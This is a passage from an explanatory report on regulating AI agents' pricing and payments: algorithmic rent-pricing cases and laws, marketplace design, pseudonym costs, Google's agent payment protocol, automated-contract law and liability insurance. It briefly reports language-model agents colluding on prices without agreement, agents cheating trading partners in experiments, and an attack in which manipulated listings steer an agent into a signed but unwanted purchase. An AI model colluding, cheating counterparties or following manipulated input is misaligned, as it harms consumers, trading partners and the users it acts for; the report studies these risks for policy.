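Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the UK's Competition Act 1998 both cover concerted practices as well as agreements. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement but still requires some contact between the firms. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. These rules leave the same gap as American law when algorithms reach high prices without contact between the firms.

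Official advisers in Europe noticed the gap early but wanted more evidence before closing it. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested that firms might eventually have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and that the law might also cover the companies that supply the expertise behind them. In 2019, Britain's Digital Competition Expert Panel wrote that the law might have to change if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating by themselves. The petrol study and the language model experiments have since supplied some of that evidence.

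### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The department alleged that landlords had agreed to share this data and to align their prices by using the software. It could therefore base its case on an alleged agreement, which a regulator would lack if pricing algorithms only observed each other's prices.

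Confidential data is useful to a cartel because advertised prices can hide discounts. A landlord might advertise an apartment for $2,000 but quietly offer a month free. Rivals cannot see this undercutting, so they cannot retaliate. Data on signed leases would reveal the discount and raise the chance of detection in the deterrence condition.

The settlement limits what rivals' data the software can use:

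- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- When RealPage trains its models, rivals' confidential data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in effect.
- Its current models may not use location data more precise than the state, and future models trained on confidential data may not go below the national level.
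- RealPage may no longer survey landlords for confidential data or host discussions among them about pricing strategy.

Year-old data can still help a model estimate how demand changes with the season, but the model can't use it to detect a discount that a competitor offered last week.

Other terms restrict the software's design. Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and any limit on how far the software can change a rent must be the same in both directions. If a rent could rise by 5 percent a week but fall by only 2 percent, a one-week surge in demand would raise a rent of $1,000 to $1,050, and the next week it could fall only to $1,029. If every landlord's software had the same rule, rents would drift upwards together.

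Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports that the federal court approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026. The settlement runs for seven years, or four if the department considers further oversight unnecessary, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Pressure*. A monitor will check on RealPage for three years, and the company must help the department in its case against the remaining landlords. WSOC-TV confirmed in May 2026 that North Carolina was still pursuing its own case.

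This settlement restricts RealPage's future conduct but lets it keep any past gains, since it pays no damages. RealPage also admits no wrongdoing. In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to landlords' settlements with renters, worth about $360 million (Monterose (2026), *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report, counts 41 landlords, all of which deny breaking the law, and millions of affected renters. Even if there were only two million renters, each would get at most $180. A renter who had overpaid by $10 a month for two years would have lost $240. Nobody has established the actual overcharge, so it is unclear whether settlements of this size would deter landlords.

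The department has also targeted incentives built into such software. A financial reward for accepting the software's recommendations works like a side payment for staying in a cartel. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), which the department filed against the landlord Willow Bridge in July 2026, would bar the company from using outside software that offers it such a reward or has a built-in minimum rent.

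Hepner, a critic quoted in Common Dreams, calls the settlement a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The evidence lends this objection some support, since German petrol stations and the agents in Fish and colleagues' study all worked with prices that any competitor could see. Limits on confidential data should matter most where the real price is hidden, as it often is with rents, and least where every price is posted on a sign or website.

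### New state laws

American states have tried several ways to go further than the RealPage settlement.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | One supplier's use of rivals' data | In force; court approval in May 2026 |
| California's AB 325 | Shared pricing algorithms, if there is an agreement or coercion | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's rent-software law | Landlords that follow shared software, and those who facilitate agreements | Landlord rule blocked since 29 September 2026; facilitator rule in force |
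| New Jersey's FAIR Act | Rent software that uses rivals' nonpublic data | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| EU and UK competition law | Agreements and concerted practices | In force, with no need for special rules where firms agree |

California's law applies to all markets. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price (Morgan Lewis, *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard*, 2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, public data counts too, but the law does not cover a system built for one firm without competitors' data. Two shops that gave each other's prices to the same language model might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm.

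They would break the law only if they had also agreed to restrain trade, or if one party had coerced another into adopting a recommended price. For this reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may prohibit little that was legal before. The law also does not define coercion.

The larger effect of California's Cartwright Act amendments may be on lawsuits. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) explains that plaintiffs who point to similar pricing no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent decisions. More cases can then reach discovery, where defendants have to hand over documents, which raises the chance of detecting a secret agreement. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).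 If authorities caught one cartel in four, a company's expected fine would be at most $1.5 million, so the fine alone would deter only collusion worth up to that amount to the company. Civil penalties and private lawsuits add to the cost.

New York went further by dropping the need to prove that landlords had agreed with one another. Under the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects prices or lease data from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends terms. The rule treats a landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement.

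RealPage challenged the rule as a restriction on speech, and Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing it. The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the judge objected that the rule does not distinguish public from nonpublic data. The rule would stop a landlord from taking advice from a consultant who had analysed public rent data.

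The decision is preliminary. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026) reports that the court described it as a close call, and *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the court found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. The attorney general asked the court on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the blocked rule.

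New Jersey's law may be easier to defend because it covers only algorithms that use nonpublic data, but it would therefore not cover a cartel that works from public prices. California's law includes public data but requires an agreement or coercion, so it would not cover algorithms that independently learned to keep prices high.

### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace can act against high prices without proving that sellers agreed to them, because it decides which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. Such rules raise the gain from undercutting, so this safeguard encourages sellers to defect from a cartel.

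Suppose two sellers split 20 customers a day evenly and earn 10 on each sale, so each makes 100 a day. A marketplace that shows customers only the cheapest seller makes undercutting more tempting. The sellers can get around this rule by alternating days on which one is a cent cheaper than the other. Each still averages about 100 a day, and customers still pay the high price.

A rule that takes past behaviour into account can end this arrangement. Suppose a seller that cuts its price gets all the exposure and keeps it until a rival charges at least 6 less. If one seller lowers its margin from 10 to 5.90, it serves all 20 customers and makes 118 a day. Its rival could take the position back only by selling below cost. The usual threat of a price war fails, however much the seller values future profits, because it makes more than its cartel share of 100 on every day that follows. Competition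 to win the position first may push the price even lower.

Johnson and colleagues prove that rules of this general kind can work even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning algorithms, the rules often had to depend on sellers' past behaviour and treat sellers unequally to help customers most. Such rules stopped the algorithms from taking turns and sharing the profit, and prices fell to low levels.

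The results come from theory and simulation, so they do not show how language-model agents or real sellers would respond. Customers who see fewer sellers may also miss a product they would have preferred. The rule also depends on the marketplace wanting low prices. Johnson and colleagues find that a marketplace can gain from low prices, but one that takes a percentage of each sale may sometimes earn more when prices are high. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Customers lost out even though there was no agreement to exploit them.

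Limits on data do not change how much a seller gains from undercutting its rivals, but they make the undercutting harder for rivals to notice. These limits can conflict with a marketplace's display of the cheapest offer, because the display also lets every seller see who has cut prices.

### Leniency for the firm that reports first

Leniency programs weaken cartel members' trust in one another. Suppose that staying in a cartel is worth 2 to each of two firms, and the fine is 10. The first firm to report pays nothing, and the other pays the full fine. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay 5. A firm that expects its partner to stay silent with probability q has an expected payoff of 2q − 10(1 − q) from silence and −5(1 − q) from reporting. It stays silent only if q is above 5/7, so even a moderate suspicion, a chance of more than 2/7 that its partner will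 report, is enough to make it confess.

Leniency for companies that report their own cartels worked in a British case involving pricing software. Trod and GB eye, which both sold posters on Amazon's UK website, agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing programs accordingly. GB eye reported the agreement and was not fined, while the Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod in 2016. Leniency would not have exposed two language models that had reached the same prices by watching each other, because there would have been no agreement to report. Steering buyers towards sellers that cut prices could still have worked, since it does not depend on what anybody knew or agreed.

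### Innocent explanations and useful software

Competing firms often charge similar prices because they have similar costs. If crude oil becomes more expensive, petrol stations will all raise their prices, whether or not they use pricing software. Assad and colleagues' study avoids much of this problem by measuring margins and comparing stations with and without nearby competitors. A court that sees only two matching price lists cannot make such a comparison. California's easier standard for starting a lawsuit may therefore lead to suits against firms that did nothing wrong, and these are expensive to defend even for firms that win.

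Pricing software can also lower prices. A landlord who misses a fall in demand may leave apartments empty at last year's rent, while a program would suggest a reduction. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues in The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025) that the company's use of nonpublic data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because the rents people pay are typically below the advertised ones. This is plausible for a single landlord, who might otherwise copy rivals' inflated advertisements. The concern remains that the same data exposes secret discounts when most landlords in a city use the software. The Justice Department and RealPage settled before trial, so no court in that case tested either account.

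Overly broad rules can discourage firms from using harmless tools. To avoid this, the RealPage settlement makes an exception for landlords with less than two years of their own records. The software may fill the gap with data from another owner's building if it is in a different metropolitan area, where the two do not compete for tenants. New Jersey's law exempts free public rent estimates and ordinary spreadsheets that a person has to analyse. Local rules may be stricter, as in Jersey City, where the ordinance also covers data from public databases. Lowenstein Sandler expects some states to permit software that others restrict. A large supplier can adapt its product to each state, but a small landlord may stop using it.

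## Identity, payment authorisation and liability

A penalty deters cheating only if somebody can find the offender again and make a person or company bear the loss. A court can find a landlord that breaks competition law and collect a fine, because the landlord has a name, an address and a building that it cannot move. An AI agent may have none of these, and its deployer can easily copy it, rename it or switch it off. Identity systems and payment records help find the offender, and contract and liability law determine who pays.

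### What a new name costs

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) was written in the early years of online auctions, when a trader could shed a bad reputation by registering again with a new email address. In its model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and anyone can look up the history of any name. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round. This strategy fails when players can easily change names, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it.

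Cooperation can survive if newcomers start at a disadvantage. Let F be the cost of a new name, V the advantage of a good record over no record, and g the gain from cheating. If cheating always ruins the record, it does not pay when

F + V ≥ g

This is the deterrence condition with F + V as the penalty. Suppose customers pay a translation agent 50 for work that costs it 40. They pay in advance if the agent has a good record, so it can gain 40 by taking the money and sending nothing. A new name costs 1, and customers pay newcomers only after delivery, with 5 less for each of the first three orders. Cheating costs the agent 1 + 15 = 16, which leaves a net gain of 24, and it can cheat again after three honest orders.

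The marketplace could stop this by raising the fee for a name to 25, or customers could stop it by extending the discount to eight orders, which raises the total cost to 41. But if only half of the cheated customers report it, F + V has to reach 80. Paying newcomers after delivery is also essential, because an agent paid in advance from the start could cheat on its first order under every name.

Distrusting newcomers does harm, since most of them have done nothing wrong. In Friedman and Resnick's game, two cooperators get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim loses 1. Established players sometimes defect on a newcomer, who has to accept it. A player that cheats gains 1 but returns as a newcomer, and is 2 worse off each time a partner defects on it. If players stay for a long time, defecting on newcomers about half the time is enough to deter cheating. If they stay for ten rounds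 on average, these defections lower the average payoff by about 5 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes.

An entry fee spares newcomers this treatment, but a fee high enough to deter a rich player may keep out a poor one. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose limiting each person to one name per marketplace. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies the name with a blind signature, a cryptographic method for signing something without seeing it. Other traders then know that the holder has no other certified name in that marketplace, but not who the holder is.

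An AI agent's deployer would have to hold the certificate, which would have to cover every copy of the agent. Companies can set up subsidiaries, so the intermediary would also need to know who owns them. Even permanent names would not guarantee cooperation, because the agents in CoopEval often misused the records they were given.

### What the user signs

Payment companies have started with the narrower question of whether an agent has permission to spend its user's money. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to answer it. A second version, released in April 2026, added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is away.

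Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for at most $200 as soon as they go on sale. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates". One limits what it may buy and the other limits what it may pay.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows these limits to the user. If the user approves, either the user's own credential or a trusted provider of agents signs the mandates digitally. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
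3. When the tickets go on sale, the merchant sends the agent a signed list of the items and the price.
4. The agent fills in a "closed" version of each mandate for this purchase and signs both with its own key. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's list, so nobody can attach the approval to a different purchase.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate, and the card network may check it too. If the purchase is within the limits, the company issues a payment credential for this purchase only.
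6. The merchant checks the other mandate against the list it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential matches the purchase.
7. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, there is no need for open mandates, because the user approves the final purchase directly.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, so an agent cannot use persuasion to exceed the $200 limit. The limit works like a hard block on a trading program. According to PayPal, the payment mandate in the first version of the protocol also showed banks and card networks that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. A bank could use this information to look more closely at purchases that an agent made alone.

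### What the record can settle in a dispute

If the user later disputes the purchase, an investigator can recompute the fingerprints, check the signatures and match the receipts to the mandates. This provides evidence of what the user approved and what each party saw, though its usefulness depends on the complaint.

| Complaint | What the record can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The tickets cost $260 | The limit was $200, so somebody failed to check it | Who has to refund the user |
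| The agent chose bad seats for $190 | The purchase was within the limits | Whether the user would have wanted them |
| The tickets never arrived | The merchant accepted the order and payment | Whether the merchant sent them |

The protocol leaves the decision to others. TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, an Italian report on purchases made by Google's Gemini assistant, explains that Google Wallet does not handle refunds, so buyers must take disputes to the seller or their bank.

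The signatures prove authority but not good conduct, so a merchant with valid signatures can still take the money and send nothing. The record still helps the buyer, because the merchant cannot deny having accepted the order. In the deterrence condition, the protocol raises the chance of detecting an agent that overspends or a merchant that changes the terms. It helps much less with poor quality, because no signature covers it.

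A valid signature does not prove that the user wanted the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol's second version, places the main weakness in the steps before signing. The signatures do not protect the product listings and messages from other agents that influence the agent's choice, so someone who manipulates this material can get a properly signed order for the wrong thing. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk in at least one of five system configurations.

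The problem extends beyond Google's design. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used automated proof software to examine AP2 and three competing protocols, and found 40 previously undocumented flaws or inconsistencies. In some cases, each step was valid by itself, but the payment or the service delivered did not match what the user had authorised. They also showed how to strengthen the rules for each violation they confirmed.

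### Records of conduct and reversible payments

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests tying an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for them. It also suggests certificates, in which a trusted party vouches for an agent's properties, and systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets where agents carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that anyone can check. A translation agent could collect a credential after each satisfactory delivery and show its collection to new customers. These credentials would supply the evidence of conduct that a payment mandate lacks, but a signature proves only who made a statement. Agents that praise one another, like the attackers in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment,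 could sign their praise too. The paper also discusses proof of personhood, which would stop one person from posing as many.

Reversing payments makes cheating less profitable. In the translation example, an honest order earns the agent 10 and cheating earns it 50. If the marketplace reverses half of the payments to cheaters, cheating earns 25 on average. The gain over honest work falls from 40 to 15, just below the 16 that a new start costs. But reversal also lets customers cheat by accepting a translation and then claiming that it never arrived.

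Card payments can already be reversed and offer some insurance. According to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, buyers keep their card's purchase protections when Gemini shops for them. A card company can charge a disputed payment back to the merchant, and the merchant's bank usually has to cover it if the merchant has disappeared. The bank therefore has a reason to check the merchant's identity before accepting it as a customer. Agents often buy data and online services from one another with digital currency, which usually offers no such protection once a payment is final.

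### What companies and governments have adopted

In April 2026, Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure login. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the protocol. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group, which is working on how an agent proves whom it acts for. Mastercard contributed a related standard called Verifiable Intent, which The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised.

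Aviv and colleagues had to build their own version of the protocol to test it because nobody had deployed it publicly. On 17 November 2026, Google announced that Gemini now uses the protocol for purchases. Users can set a hard spending cap, and supported Visa and Mastercard cards use digital tokens in place of card numbers. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the payment features start in the United States and that the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Google concedes that the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. The launch is too recent to show whether signed mandates reduce disputes or fraud.

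Another protocol, x402, lets an agent pay for a web page or service as part of the request for it. Jiang and colleagues cite a reported 75 million x402 transactions in 30 days. This figure does not show how much the agents spent or how often somebody cheated.

In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win. If so, an agent's history in one system might be invisible in another, and a cheater could switch systems instead of buying a new name. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes one effort by companies to connect protocols and simplify payments for agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping safeguards in place.

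Governments have mostly supported voluntary standards. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on identity and authorisation for agents. Such standards could give marketplaces a common way to check who an agent acts for, but dishonest deployers can choose not to adopt them.

### Who has to honour an agent's contract

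A trading partner that knows whose agent it dealt with still needs a rule that makes the deployer responsible. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, offers one in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which has legal force only in countries that enact it.

Under UNCITRAL's model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, that agreement applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, so an agent cannot itself owe money.

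Suppose a bakery's agent orders 10,000 kilos of flour instead of 1,000. The order counts as the bakery's, but the model law mostly leaves it to existing contract law whether the bakery has to pay for all the flour. Under an optional rule in the model law, the mill may not rely on the order if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery did not expect it. This rule reduces what sellers can gain by looking for other deployers' faulty agents and exploiting their mistakes.

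A case from Singapore shows how much can depend on such a rule. In April 2017, a fault cut off the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine from outside prices. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to offer a fallback price of about 10 bitcoins for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software forced other customers to sell their bitcoins at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

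In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse trades that B2C2's program had made at far above the market price. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake that B2C2 must have recognised. Because the programs made no choices of their own, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known and believed, from writing the program until the trades took place. The programmer had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake. One judge disagreed, reasoning that any honest trader who saw the trades would have recognised an error at once.

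UNCITRAL's optional rule might have led to a different result, because it also covers what the other party should have known. The majority's approach is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody sets the model's offers in advance the way B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and awarded the customer about C$650. The model law has a similar rule, under which nobody escapes the consequences of breaking the law solely because an automated system did it.

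The model law does not cover a deployer's claims against the company that supplied its agent, or settle how companies should divide the risk between themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms that businesses could use when automated systems make their contracts. The European Law Institute had not adopted the draft when it appeared in May 2026.

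### Deployers who cannot pay

A deployer may accept full responsibility and still have too little reason to be careful, because it may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people in this position have less to lose than their victims do, so they take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

Suppose a deployer has assets of 100 and runs an agent that has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 of harm. Testing the agent costs 20 and lowers the chance to 2 percent, so it is worthwhile because it prevents 80 of expected harm. But a court can take only the deployer's 100, so testing reduces the deployer's own expected loss by 8 percent of 100, or 8, and it will not spend 20 to save that. It would need at least 250 to lose before it had a financial reason to test.

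The law could require deployers to carry liability insurance. If the insurer can see whether a deployer tested its agent, it can charge a premium of about 100 without testing and 20 with it. Testing then saves the deployer 80 and costs 20. If the insurer cannot see this, it will charge everyone 100, and testing saves nothing. The deployer then has even less reason to test than it had without insurance, because the policy also protects the 100 of its own money that was at risk. The insurance still compensates victims, and the premium discourages people from running agents that are worth less than the harm they are likely to cause.

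A deposit works without anyone inspecting the agent. If the deployer has to put up 250 and loses it when the agent causes harm, testing saves the deployer 20 on average, which is exactly what testing costs. But a deployer that owns only 100 cannot put up 250, so the requirement would shut it out of the market even if it were willing to test.

Insurance is better suited to accidents than to defection. Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so a deployer that told its agent to cheat would have to pay for the damage itself. If an agent cheated without being told to, the insurer and the deployer might disagree about whether the policy applied. Insurers also rely on claims arising independently. If thousands of deployers use the same model, one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once.

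Making the developer liable as well is another way to find somebody who can pay. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

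The EU's Product Liability Directive would not cover most of the defection that agents have shown in experiments. It excludes purely financial losses, such as money that a buyer's agent paid for missing tickets, and companies cannot claim compensation for their own losses. An agent that cheats a supplier on its deployer's instructions may not count as defective either. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025. Victims of financial defection will therefore depend mainly on contract law, fraud law and their payment system's protections.

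### Privacy, gatekeepers and small deployers

Any system that can recognise a returning cheater can also track honest users. A complete record of an agent's purchases could reveal its user's health or politics, and a company's records could reveal its suppliers and business plans. Friedman and Resnick point out that whistleblowers and people with stigmatised illnesses depend on anonymity. Google's protocol limits the risk by requiring an agent to show each party only the parts of the open mandates that party needs, so a merchant selling a ticket does not see what else the user authorised. But somebody still has to store mandates and receipts safely for long enough to settle disputes.

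Blind signatures could protect privacy while limiting each deployer to one pseudonym. The marketplace could then exclude a cheater without learning who it was. However, a victim would need the deployer's real name to sue for compensation, unless the deployer had lodged a deposit. The privacy a marketplace can offer therefore depends partly on how much it holds in deposits.

A few large firms could also end up controlling access. Merchants and card companies may accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers, and whoever maintains that list can decide which agents can buy anything. Google designed the protocol and supplies one of the largest shopping agents, while Visa and Mastercard help write the standard and run the networks that most cards use. Handing the protocol to an industry association makes it harder for one company to change the rules alone, but it does not protect a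 newcomer that all the established members want to keep out.

Most of these safeguards would burden small deployers more than large deployers. An insurance premium of 100 is trivial for a company with a million customers, but it may exceed everything a hobbyist's agent earns. Distrust of newcomers has a similar effect, because a large company can build a record quickly or rely on the one it already has. Wikimedia volunteers raised the same objection when the foundation tied higher limits to identification.

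A marketplace could reduce this burden by matching its requirements to how much an agent could gain by cheating. In the translation example, a newcomer could start with a free name if customers paid it only after delivery. Later, customers could pay in advance, as long as the sums were small enough that the agent could not gain more by cheating than its record was worth. The marketplace would then need deposits, insurance or a verified legal name only for larger orders. It would also have to add up everything that one deployer's agents owed at the same time, because a deployer could collect a large sum through small advances to many copies of an agent.
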